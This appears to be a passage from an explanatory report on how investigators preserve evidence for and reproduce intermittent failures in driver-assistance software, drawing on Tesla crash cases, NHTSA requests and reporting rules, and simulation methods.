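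Most logs would not record this effect. If replays of one recording give different results, an engineer can fix the order of calculation and check whether the variation disappears. Shin lists floating-point error and task scheduling among the causes of varying results in simulators, but this is much weaker evidence than a documented failure in a car would be.

Moving a network from the laboratory to the car can cause a larger numerical difference. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees said that models may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise them for a vehicle's limited computer. To make a network fast enough, engineers may store its numbers less precisely or remove parts of it. The changed behaviour may be repeatable, but investigators who replay a crash on the original network could fail to reproduce the error.

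### Overload and heat

At 30 pictures a second, the driving computer has about 33 milliseconds to process each one. Suppose the work normally takes 28 milliseconds. After a long drive on a hot day, the chip may slow down by a fifth to avoid overheating, and the same work then takes 35. If the software processes every picture in turn, it will be half a second behind after ten seconds, and at 70 mph the car covers almost 16 metres in half a second. If the software skips pictures to keep up, its information stays current but has gaps. Processing can also take too long on a cool day at a crowded junction, because the software has more objects to track.

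This kind of failure appears in the recorded data as a rise in processing time, along with a high chip temperature, a reduced clock speed or missing images. Investigators can test for it by replaying the recorded drive on the same hardware at the same temperature and workload, and then again with better cooling. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees explained that software simulation alone cannot expose hardware failures and delays, which require tests with the real hardware connected.

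The AMCI director suggested overload as one possible explanation for FSD's inconsistency, but this is unconfirmed. Irregular running of neural networks in production cars is documented in Tesla's 2021 recall, although the cause was a communication fault rather than overload.

### Misaligned sensors and loose connections

A camera can take perfect pictures and still cause errors if it points in slightly the wrong direction. A sideways error of half a degree makes a car 100 metres ahead appear 87 centimetres to the side of its true position, which may be enough to place it partly in the wrong lane. A vertical error can affect distance estimates, because software can judge an object's distance by how far below the horizon it touches the road. For a camera 1.4 metres above the ground, an object 100 metres away touches the road 0.8 degrees below the horizon. If the camera points 0.2 degrees too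 low and the software does not correct for this, the object appears to be 133 metres away.

Software can correct for a misaligned camera by estimating its angle while the car drives, so the problem may come and go with a heavy load or appear briefly after a windscreen replacement. The recording shows a consistent bias, with every object placed a little too far away or too far to the left. To confirm the cause, a technician can measure the camera's angle against a target, and an engineer can then rerun the recording with the corrected angle.

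Loose connections fail less consistently. A worn connector may lose contact for a few milliseconds when the car hits a bump, then work normally by the time a technician tests it. The best evidence is a count of communication errors, especially if several devices on the same cable lost data together. The technician can then shake, heat and cool the wiring while monitoring the signal. Software can also cause communication failures, as it did in both the Tesla and Ford recalls, so lost data do not prove that a cable is bad.

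Song and colleagues found in interviews that software, hardware and integration faults interrupt tests and force engineers to restart systems repeatedly. Intermittent hardware faults therefore hinder development, but the interviews do not show how often they cause driving errors in customers' cars.

### Errors that grow with running time

Some errors are harmless at first but grow for as long as the computer stays on. The classic example comes from missile defence, so it shows the mechanism but is not evidence of a fault in any car. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the computer calculated time.

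The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, a number that has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer cut off the extra digits, which made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds too short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds.

The Patriot used the time to predict where its radar should search for a missile next. According to GAO, the error shifted this search area by 55 metres after eight hours and by 687 metres after 100 hours. After about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

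The failure resulted from an incomplete software change as well as rounding. Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are slightly short, the errors almost cancel. But programmers had added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the places that needed it. This partial improvement made the old error dangerous, because the program now subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.

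Restarting the Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting a car's computer could also clear an accumulated error and remove the evidence, so an investigator needs to know how long the computer had been running. The investigator can then leave an identical computer on for that long, or set its internal clock forward, before replaying the drive. Two weeks before the attack, the Army learned from Israeli data that the Patriot lost accuracy after running for eight hours, but it warned users only about "very long run times" and gave no limit. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

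### What studies of driving-software bugs have found

Open-source projects give some idea of how common these faults are. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) classified 499 bugs in two of them, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. Incorrect algorithms caused 139 bugs and incorrect configurations caused 136. There were 29 numerical errors, 15 memory errors and six concurrency errors, which are faults in how simultaneous tasks share data and time. Sensor-calibration software had 22 bugs. Only two of the 21 memory and concurrency bugs affected driving, both through speed control.

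Chen and colleagues later studied 1,331 bug fixes made in the same two projects up to November 2023. Changes to path planning were the largest category, at 22.9%. Corrections to the flow of data made up 13.6%, and improvements in how modules work together 6.5%. Real-time processing accounted for 1.2%, and concurrency for 0.3%.

Both projects aim at Level 4 driving, whereas openpilot is a Level 2 system and so closer to the products that drivers supervise. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that Tang and colleagues classified 235 openpilot bugs and found that 31% concerned the interface with different car models and 26% concerned planning or control. The large share of interface bugs makes sense for a device that owners add to many makes of car, but it may not apply to a carmaker that writes software for its own vehicles.

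All these counts probably understate intermittent faults, because the samples include only bugs that someone has noticed and, usually, fixed. Chen and colleagues also included only fixes that changed a single file, but fixing a timing fault between two modules may require changes to both. Still, the results are a reason to check the planning logic and the configuration before concluding that a rare race condition is the cause.

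### When an update introduces a new error

An update can correct one error and introduce another, called a *regression*. Regressions are a particular problem with neural networks, because retraining a network to handle one scene better also changes how it responds to others. Suppose an old version fails in 100 of 100,000 recorded scenes, and the new version fixes 80 of those failures but introduces 40 new ones. Total failures fall from 100 to 60, but the car now makes mistakes in 40 scenes that it used to handle. If one of those scenes is on a driver's commute, years of good experience with the old version will give the driver false confidence.

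An update to software outside the driving system may also cause a failure. On 10 October 2025, some owners of Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids installed an update to their infotainment system, according to WardsAuto. The update could disrupt communication between the module that connects the car to outside networks and the processor that controls its hybrid drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) describes how the processor could then reset on the road and cut the car's power without warning. By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. An investigator therefore needs the update history of the whole car, including systems that seem unrelated to driving.

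Two cars of the same model may also run different software versions on the same day. Tesla's correction reached all but 17 of the affected cars within a week of the faulty release. Volvo's took longer. NHTSA reported that about 1,000 of the 11,469 recalled cars still lacked it in mid-July 2025, a month after the recall.

A group of complaints soon after a release is a clue that the update is involved. Volvo's first report came 18 days after the release of the faulty brake software. NHTSA's earlier report under the same recall number dates that release to 25 April. Better evidence comes from running the same recording, or the same sequence of actions, on the old and new versions with everything else unchanged. If only the new version fails, the update either introduced the fault or exposed an older one. In the Patriot, the rounding error had been in the software long before an update stopped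 it from cancelling out.

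## Collecting the evidence after a failure

An investigator needs to protect the car's data before trying to explain the failure, because a software update can replace the version that failed and a restart can erase the conditions that caused the failure. A sensible order is to preserve the car and its storage, identify the exact software and hardware versions, recover the video and logs, align their timestamps, build a second-by-second timeline, and then search for similar events in other cars.

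If there was no crash, the driver is usually the only person who can start collecting evidence. A dashcam will soon record over its footage, so the driver should save the clip at once and write down the time, place, weather and software version.

### Preserving the car and its computers

In a Florida lawsuit known as the Benavides case, the most important record of a fatal crash was missing for years. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he bent to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

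*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla normally collects crash data. The car's computer packs the data into a file called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla, whose servers unpack it and distribute the contents. Tesla can then make an augmented video, which shows the camera images together with what the system detected and planned.

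Tesla said that it had never received this snapshot. It had searched its indexes for the identifiers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, and found neither. But the car had sent the snapshot within moments of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. The contents of a file marked for deletion usually remain until the computer overwrites them.

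The car's own copy was therefore at risk whenever somebody turned the computer on. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. The technician later testified that he had never powered it on, but Tesla acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data that day. A forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs said that powering it on starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, and that these put the snapshot at risk.

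The plaintiffs obtained the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024. A hacker working for them searched a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of its storage, so that he could not alter the original. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

Investigators should copy the storage before they restart anything. If the car is still on, they should first photograph the screen and note how long the computer has been running, because shutting the computer down will clear its working memory. They should also write to the manufacturer the same day, asking it to keep all data from the car and to search by time and place as well as by identifier. The manufacturer's copy may be the only usable one. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened access to its computers and that he would not be able to extract the data if the same crash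 happened now.

In an April 2025 order, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida called Tesla's failure to find the data negligent and made the company pay the plaintiffs' related costs. She did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had willfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy them. The plaintiffs' lawyers still believe Tesla acted intentionally. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its servers, but this does not establish why.

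The jury later found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million against it. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending in the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

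### What each record can and cannot show

Once the storage is safe, the investigator can read from it which versions of the driving software, other firmware and computer hardware the car was using. A later test is informative only if it uses the same combination.

The *crash recorder*, or event data recorder, saves basic measurements around an impact in a small memory. In many American cars it keeps about five seconds of speed, accelerator and brake data, sampled twice a second. It can survive severe damage. After a Tesla crashed near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, early claims were that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB repaired the fire-damaged recorder and found that both front seats had been occupied with the belts fastened, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8% (thevergetoday.pages.dev, *Tesla crash texas driver seat occupied ntsb*, 2021).

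The recorder stores no images, and investigators cannot determine from its data why the software chose a path. A brief steering movement can be missed if it falls between two samples, and a near miss may not trigger a recording at all.

*Internal network logs*, or CAN (Controller Area Network) logs, contain the messages that the car's computers exchange, often many times a second. Investigators can use them to distinguish a command from its result, such as a braking request from the resulting brake pressure. The logs would be especially useful in a case like Krikorian's, where the wheel jerked and the driver also turned it. If the log includes both the torque from the driver's hands and the torque that the system requested from the steering motor, an investigator can tell which came first. But decoding the logs normally requires the manufacturer's key, and they don't include messages that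 never reached the network.

*Camera video* shows the scene independently of what the software detected. It can show that a pedestrian was visible, but not whether the software recognised her. The saved video may also differ from the images that the network received, because compression and processing can remove detail. A clear recording is therefore weak evidence that the network received clear images.

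The *planned path* is the route the software intended to follow, and it helps distinguish a perception error from a planning error. In the augmented video from the Benavides case, the car detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet planned a path through the parked vehicle. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds, and stopping within that distance requires very hard braking, at 7.4 metres per second squared. The plaintiffs contended that the car's radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet, where stopping would have required only 3.6 metres per second squared. The radar data and the object list can both be accurate, since the software may have ignored the radar echo, as BlueCruise does at high speed.

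Tesla's lawyer said this video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him. Both claims can be true. Logs can establish what the car and driver did, but not how a jury should divide the responsibility.

*Driver-monitoring data* may include where the driver was looking or the force of their hands on the wheel. The data can show that a driver looked away, but not that a driver who was facing the road had noticed the hazard. Sunglasses or poor light may leave gaps in the eye-tracking data.

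### Aligning the clocks and building the timeline

These records often use different clocks. To align them, the investigator finds an event that appears in several records, usually the impact, and compares its timestamps to find the offset. A second shared event, such as a bump in the road, reveals any drift. If the video lags the network log by 0.4 seconds at a bump ten minutes before the crash and by 0.7 seconds at the impact, its clock is losing 0.3 seconds every ten minutes relative to the log's clock.

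Time zones can cause simpler mistakes. A crash at 8:03 p.m. on 19 June in Texas is timestamped 01:03 on 20 June in UTC, the international standard time, so a search for records from 19 June could miss it.

Suppose a car travelling at 60 mph hits a stopped vehicle in a dust cloud. On the aligned timeline, the dust appears in the video 10 seconds before impact. The software registers poor visibility 4 seconds before impact, and a warning appears on the screen at 2.5 seconds. The driver looks back at the road at 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.8 seconds.

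The software therefore took six seconds to recognise the dust and another second and a half to warn the driver, who had 67 metres left. But if the video clock is wrong by five seconds, the dust may have appeared only five seconds before the crash, in which case the software recognised it in one second. The investigator should give each time with its uncertainty, because an error this large would change the explanation from slow detection to a sudden dust cloud.

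### NHTSA's July 2026 request as a checklist

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for information about FSD crashes in poor visibility, including the nine crashes described earlier. The request can serve as a checklist for other investigations of supervised driving systems.

| Evidence NHTSA requested | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Crashes with FSD engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until it ended | Was the system driving, or had the driver recently taken over? |
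| FSD version, firmware and installed visibility features | Which software should engineers test? |
| Number and types of visibility alerts during the drive | Did the system detect the problem and warn the driver? |
| Time from the last alert to the crash | How long did the driver have after the warning? |
| Crash recorder data, internal network logs and speed at impact | What did the driver and the car do? |
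| Video with and without annotations | What was visible, and what did the software detect? |
| Drawing of the planned path with relevant road users | Where did the system intend to go? |
| Recreation of the driver's display | What could the driver have seen on the screen? |

The 15-second window matters because a system may hand control back to the driver just before an impact. A record of its state at the moment of the crash would then show the system as off, even if it had created the danger.

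NHTSA also asked Tesla to separate visual alerts, alerts with sound, and alerts that were not presented to the driver. An alert of the last kind would mean that the system had detected a problem without telling the driver. The recreated display has to match the software version the car was running at the time, because a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even an accurate recreation cannot show whether the driver looked at the screen.

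The manufacturer's software produces annotated videos and recreations, so the investigator should ask for the original data as well. NHTSA requested the creation date, author and modification history of each document, which makes later changes easier to detect.

In one item, NHTSA asked which poor-visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise at all. In those conditions, FSD would give no alert and the log might contain no unusual entry. NHTSA also requested counts of false negatives, the cases in which the software failed to recognise poor visibility. Tesla can count these only if a person or another source has established the actual visibility.

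### How the records changed the account of the Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). It would be easy to infer from that account that FSD drove the car into the house.

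Four days later, Tesla gave a different account. Its vice president of AI software wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. He said the car reached 73 mph and the pedal was still down after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This explanation needed checking because Tesla had an obvious interest in it.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July, supports Tesla's account. Data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Security cameras recorded it going straight on at a junction where the road required a right turn.

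The driver's statement was true in one sense, since he had engaged FSD, but it left out the action that best explains the speed. The sequence is also physically plausible. Accelerating from 30 to 73 mph at 4 metres per second squared would take about 4.8 seconds and 110 metres. An investigator could check whether the speed in the security footage rises with the pedal position in the log.

The pedal data are strong evidence against the idea that FSD set that speed. They do not show whether the driver pressed the pedal deliberately, by mistake or in reaction to something the car had done. The preliminary report also gives no duration for the override and does not establish whether FSD was still steering. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, according to Covering Katy News, and a court may need to know what he intended as well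 as whether he pressed the pedal.

### Searching the fleet for near misses

A timeline from one car can suggest a triggering condition, but the investigator needs to know whether other cars have encountered it. The manufacturer can search for it, for example by finding every drive on one software version in which the system lost track of a stopped vehicle for half a second with the sun ahead. The search should include drives that ended well. If the system handled the same light correctly 10,000 times, low sun alone is a poor explanation for the failure.

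Manufacturers cannot store everything. Eight cameras that each produce five megabits a second would generate 18 gigabytes an hour, or 18 million gigabytes a day from a million cars driven for one hour each. The cars therefore have to select which moments to save, and any data that doesn't meet the selection rules may be lost.

Saving data whenever the driver intervenes can capture errors the driver noticed, but it also produces many false alarms, because drivers also take over to choose another lane, park or hurry through a junction. Saving only abrupt interventions will miss errors that an attentive driver handled by taking over early and smoothly. Interventions also depend on the driver's attention, so they are least useful when supervision fails.

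The car can measure hard braking and sudden steering directly, so detecting them does not depend on the driver's judgement in the same way. But these triggers miss errors that involve no sudden movement, such as drifting gently towards another lane or driving smoothly through a red light. They can also miss phantom braking if the threshold is too high. In many complaints, the car loses 15 mph in two seconds, a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, so a rule that saves only events above 4 would not save it.

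Manufacturers can also run candidate software alongside the active version, a method often called *shadow mode*. Both versions receive the same sensor data, but only the active one controls the car. If the active version continues at 60 mph and the candidate would have braked, the car records the difference for review. This can reveal an error even when the driver noticed nothing and nobody was hurt.

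The candidate may be the one that is wrong, however, so someone has to check the disagreements. Two versions trained on similar data may also miss the same overturned truck, in which case they will agree and the car will save no data. Because the candidate never controls the car, engineers need a simulation to estimate what would have happened after it first chose a different action.

Comparing two methods can suggest how many errors both have missed. Suppose interventions reveal 60 errors and shadow mode reveals 50, with 30 found by both, making 80 different errors in all. If the methods are independent, the estimated total is 60 times 50 divided by 30, or 100, which leaves 20 undiscovered. But if there were another 100 errors that neither the driver nor either version of the software could recognise, the two lists and the estimate would stay the same, although the true total would be 200.

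To find those errors, the manufacturer needs evidence that doesn't come from the driver or the driving system. People can review a random sample of ordinary drives, or a computer can compare the car's movements with a map of stop signs and the known timing of traffic lights. Random review takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If an error occurs once in 10,000 miles, reviewers would have to examine an average of 30,000 miles to find three examples. But random review is the best way to check whether the computer's rules are missing something important.

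### What reaches regulators and the public

Outside investigators can rarely search a manufacturer's fleet, so they depend on what the company reports. In the United States, the main source is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from the date it was issued.

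For a Level 2 system, a company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the crash involved a death, someone's transport to hospital, an impact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployment. The company must report within five days of receiving notice of the crash. An unverified complaint, lawsuit or news story can count as notice.

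Consumer Reports pointed out that, under the 2025 amendment, a company no longer has to report a Level 2 car's crash merely because the car needed towing. If a car under FSD mounts a kerb and breaks its suspension, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, the crash can now stay out of the federal record, which never included near misses. The change reduces paperwork, but it also removes from the record crashes that might reveal a defect before someone is hurt.

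A report also doesn't mean that the system caused the crash. A case like Katy can qualify even though the driver had overridden FSD, which matters for anyone using the reports to compare crash rates. NHTSA says that in some older reports, companies misclassified Level 2 systems as more highly automated ones, or the reverse.

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the name or version of the automation system, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the narrative. For an intermittent failure, these may be the most useful parts of the report. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla withholds all three in virtually all its reports, including 99.9% of the narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives.

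Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, so its redactions hide much of the national record. Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance on, so that share is not evidence that its systems are worse. Lambert has matched some redacted reports to news coverage by city, vehicle, time and outcome. This can identify a crash, but it cannot recover the software version or the sequence of events.

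Some reports have also arrived late. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla in October 2025 after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The list attached to the request has more than 110 report numbers. At least one, 13781-7181, is also among the low-visibility crash reports that NHTSA listed in July 2026, so late reporting may have directly affected a defect investigation.

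NHTSA asked whether communication problems in the cars had kept crash data from reaching Tesla, and whether outages had interrupted Tesla's databases or the flow of data from cars. Tesla had also recognised that some data sources were not identifying reportable crashes as intended, and had begun reprocessing older data. In some cases Tesla listed a data privacy request or the NTSB as the source of its notice, which suggests that its automatic detection did not always find a crash first. The letter opened an inquiry and did not find that Tesla had broken the rules.

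Tesla admitted that its labels did not uniformly identify crashes with the system engaged. A search may therefore never find a mislabeled crash, whereas a late report can still correct the record. An investigator should ask how the company searched, which cars and dates its data covered, and whether it tested the search on crashes already known from police or court records. If the search misses several of those, its failure to find similar events elsewhere is weak evidence that none occurred.

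## Reproducing the failure

Once the records are safe, an investigator can try to make the failure happen again. The easiest way is log replay, which means running the driving software again on the recorded sensor data. Replaying the data with small changes takes little more work. Rebuilding the scene in a simulator can take weeks, and returning to the place in the same light and traffic requires a car, a trained driver and a lot of time. It usually makes sense to work in that order, because an easy test can show which of the harder ones is worth doing.

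### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a car fails at random on one pass in 200 through an intersection. Each pass has a 0.995 chance of being clean, so the chance of 20 clean passes in a row is 0.995 to the 20th power, or about 90%. An investigator who tries 20 times and sees no failure has learned very little. It takes 598 passes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a quick approximation of 600.

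| Failure rate | Passes for a 95% chance of seeing it | Driving time at four minutes a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 40 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 200 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,000 hours |

The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If the car makes about 600 clean passes with the new software, the investigator can reject the old rate of one in 200 at the same 95% level, because a car that still failed that often would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. The failure may still occur, but less often. A repair that only halved the rate would produce 600 clean passes 22% of the time. A repair that removed nine-tenths of the failures would still produce at least one failure in 600 passes 26% of the time, so one failure doesn't prove that the repair was useless. An investigator who plans in advance to tolerate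 one failure needs about 950 passes to reject the old rate.

These numbers assume that the passes are independent, but 600 passes on one cloudy afternoon are not independent. Finding the triggering condition is far more useful than extra driving, because it sharply reduces the number of passes needed. Suppose the sun is low on 1% of passes and the car fails on half of those, which again makes one failure in 200. An investigator who can recreate the low sun needs only five passes for a 97% chance of seeing the failure.

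### Replaying the log

To replay a failure, engineers load the exact software version onto the same type of computer and feed it the recorded images, speed and position with their original timing. They start well before the failure so the tracker can rebuild the memory it had on the road. They then compare the new outputs with the logged ones. If the two differ during an uneventful stretch, either the replay is set up wrongly or the computer's results vary from run to run, and the engineers need to find out which.

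If the failure appears in the replay, the recorded inputs and that software are enough to cause it. Engineers can stop the replay at any camera frame and inspect the intermediate data. If only some replays fail, they need to capture one that does. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) cites rr, a debugger that Mozilla used to catch intermittent test failures in ordinary software. Such a tool controls sources of variation such as task scheduling, so engineers need to capture a failure only once to study it. This would be harder on a driving computer, whose processors perform thousands of operations in parallel.

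A replay that runs without the failure is weaker evidence than one that reproduces it. The log may not include what caused the failure, such as high processor load or a chip's state at startup, and compression may have removed image detail that mattered.

Replay also becomes unrealistic once the software acts differently from the recording. Suppose a car approached a stopped van at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, without braking. An engineer replays the drive on a corrected version of the software, which starts to brake at 3 metres per second squared. After two seconds, a real car would have slowed to 14 metres per second and be 6 metres further back than the recorded one. But the recorded images and speed data still show the car approaching the van at 20 metres per second. Because its braking appears to have no effect, the software may brake harder.

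The replay is therefore good evidence that the new version would have started to brake, but it doesn't reliably show whether the car would have stopped in time. Engineers can mark when the position error becomes too large to ignore. If the limit is 20 centimetres, the error reaches it less than 0.4 seconds after the new version starts to brake. A driver's intervention causes a similar problem, because from then on the recording shows how the driver drove.

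Replaying a crash recording on newer software can help show whether an update would have prevented the crash. In its July 2026 letter about FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether direct photon-counting would have improved detection, and to explain any case where it could not make that assessment. The assessment may well be impossible for some crashes. If photon-counting needs the sensor's raw readings and the car saved only processed video, the recording lacks the necessary data. Tesla's earlier estimate that a different update "may have affected" three of nine incidents is hard to judge because NHTSA published the result without the method.

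### Replaying with small changes

A replay can come close to failing even when the failure doesn't recur. Engineers test for this by replaying many slightly altered copies of the recording. They might shift the pictures by one pixel, change the brightness by 1% or delay a message by 20 milliseconds. Suppose the car fails in 30 of 1,000 altered copies. The engineers then make the same alterations to a recording of the same intersection on a day when the car behaved well, and only one copy in 1,000 fails. The first drive was evidently much closer to a point where the software's decision changes.

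Pass and fail are crude measures, so it helps to also record the lowest confidence score in each run. If the threshold is 0.50 and the score for a stopped car typically falls to 0.51 in one drive and 0.62 in the other, a few dozen runs may be enough to show the difference.

The 3% figure depends on how large the alterations are, and larger ones would usually produce more failures, so it does not measure the failure rate on the road. Some alterations are also unrealistic, and a network may fail on a picture that no camera would record. For example, brightening every pixel equally is a poor imitation of the sun shining into a lens, which washes out one part of the picture and may add streaks to another. A sensible safeguard is to drive past the same spot several times, measure how much the real images differ, and keep the alterations within that range.

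### Rebuilding the scene in simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the software's actions change what its cameras record next. If it brakes, a van ahead approaches more slowly. Engineers can therefore study what happens after the point where a replay stops being valid, including what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

Engineers can build such a simulation from recorded video using 3D Gaussian splatting. The computer represents the street as a cloud of soft blobs, often millions of them, each with a position, size, colour and opacity. It renders the cloud from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the real picture and adjusts the blobs until the two match. It can then render the street from positions the car never occupied. Engineers usually model moving road users separately so they can change a pedestrian's path without distorting the buildings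 behind her.

Song and colleagues found that testers already replay, reconstruct and extend recorded drives in this way. Their interviewees thought Gaussian splatting could make simulation more realistic, but said it still handles materials, reflections and objects that change shape poorly. These weaknesses are serious when investigating glare, because the reflection of a low sun on a wet road changes with the camera's position.

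Engineers can check a reconstruction by leaving out every tenth picture while building it, then rendering those pictures and comparing them with the originals. The average difference per pixel can be small even if the reconstruction gets a traffic light wrong, since a distant light covers only a few pixels. A more relevant check is to run the perception software on both the real and the rendered pictures. If a stopped car scores 0.48 in the real picture and 0.54 in the rendered one, the two may look identical to a person, but the score has crossed the 0.50 threshold, so the simulation will not reproduce the failure.

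The full driving software should also repeat the recorded drive, including the failure, before anyone changes the scene. Even then, the reconstruction becomes less reliable as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. A car that swerves into the next lane is about 3.5 metres from where the cameras were, and those cameras may not have recorded the far side of the van.

If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, a following car that keeps to its recorded path will drive into it, and that crash is an artefact of the simulation. Engineers can give the following car a simulated driver who reacts, but the result then depends partly on their assumptions about how people drive.

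How realistic a simulation must be depends on its purpose. Song and colleagues' interviewees said a simulator may be good enough to test planning but not perception, because lighting and shadows are costly to reproduce. They reported no established method for deciding when a scene is realistic enough. A reconstruction is therefore more convincing as evidence about a planning error than as evidence that a camera would have missed something.

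### Why identical simulations give different results

A simulator can also give different results when nothing has changed. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between repeated tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, even with the same starting conditions and history of events. It proposes measuring how much each road user's position varies between runs at each moment, and taking the largest value. Engineers can then control the suspected sources of variation until that value is small enough for their purpose.

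Besides the rounding and scheduling effects described earlier, Shin lists the set-up of the game engine as a cause. The engine may, for example, use a variable time step, which moves the simulated world forward by however long the last picture took to draw. At 20 metres per second, a car advances 60 centimetres if the picture took 30 milliseconds and 70 centimetres if it took 35. The software therefore receives pictures from slightly different positions in each run, and each small difference in steering affects the next picture. Fixed time steps remove this source of variation, though others may remain.

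Estimates of how often simulated tests give inconsistent results differ widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1% and 5% of test cases, depending on how a failed test was defined, were "flaky", meaning that their outcomes varied between runs. The researchers discarded these cases, which was reasonable for building a dataset, but someone investigating an intermittent failure should keep them because they may be the ones that resemble that failure.

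*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites much higher figures from an earlier study of several driving-test configurations by Amini and colleagues. Soft flakiness, in which measurements such as the gap to another car vary between runs, affected between 4% and 68% of the tests. Hard flakiness, in which the verdict changes between pass and fail, reached 74% in some configurations. Rerunning the tests also changed the number of failures found. These rates vary too widely to give a typical figure for simulators, so a team needs to measure the rate in its own.

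Changing the simulator can also reverse a result. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping system on the same road failed in the Donkey and BeamNG simulators but not in Udacity. Agreement between independent simulators is better evidence than a result from a single simulator, although all of them may leave out the same effect, such as glare inside a lens.

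Because the failure is intermittent, an investigator has to compare failure rates over many runs. Suppose the old software fails in 10 of 100 simulated runs and the repaired version fails in 4 of 100. If the repair had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six. If the two versions instead failed in 100 and 40 of 1,000 runs each, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Running the unchanged software in two separate batches shows how much the results vary without any repair.

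### Returning to the place

A return visit tests the whole car, with its real cameras, computer, heat and vibration, so if the failure recurs, the simulator can't be the cause. But the conditions are hard to recreate. The sun moves about one degree across the sky every four minutes. If a failure requires the sun to be within two degrees of a particular direction, the window lasts about 16 minutes, enough for four passes. At that pace, 600 passes would take 150 clear evenings, and the sun's position at that time of evening would change long before the end. After a failure on 20 October, the sun doesn't return to nearly the same path until about 21 February, and then at a different clock time.

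Reproducing a failure at a traffic light can also depend on timing. If a car fails only when the light turns yellow during a particular two seconds of its approach, and the signal cycle lasts 90 seconds, about one random approach in 45 will recreate the situation. A driver who knows the signal timing can plan each approach so that the light turns yellow in those two seconds.

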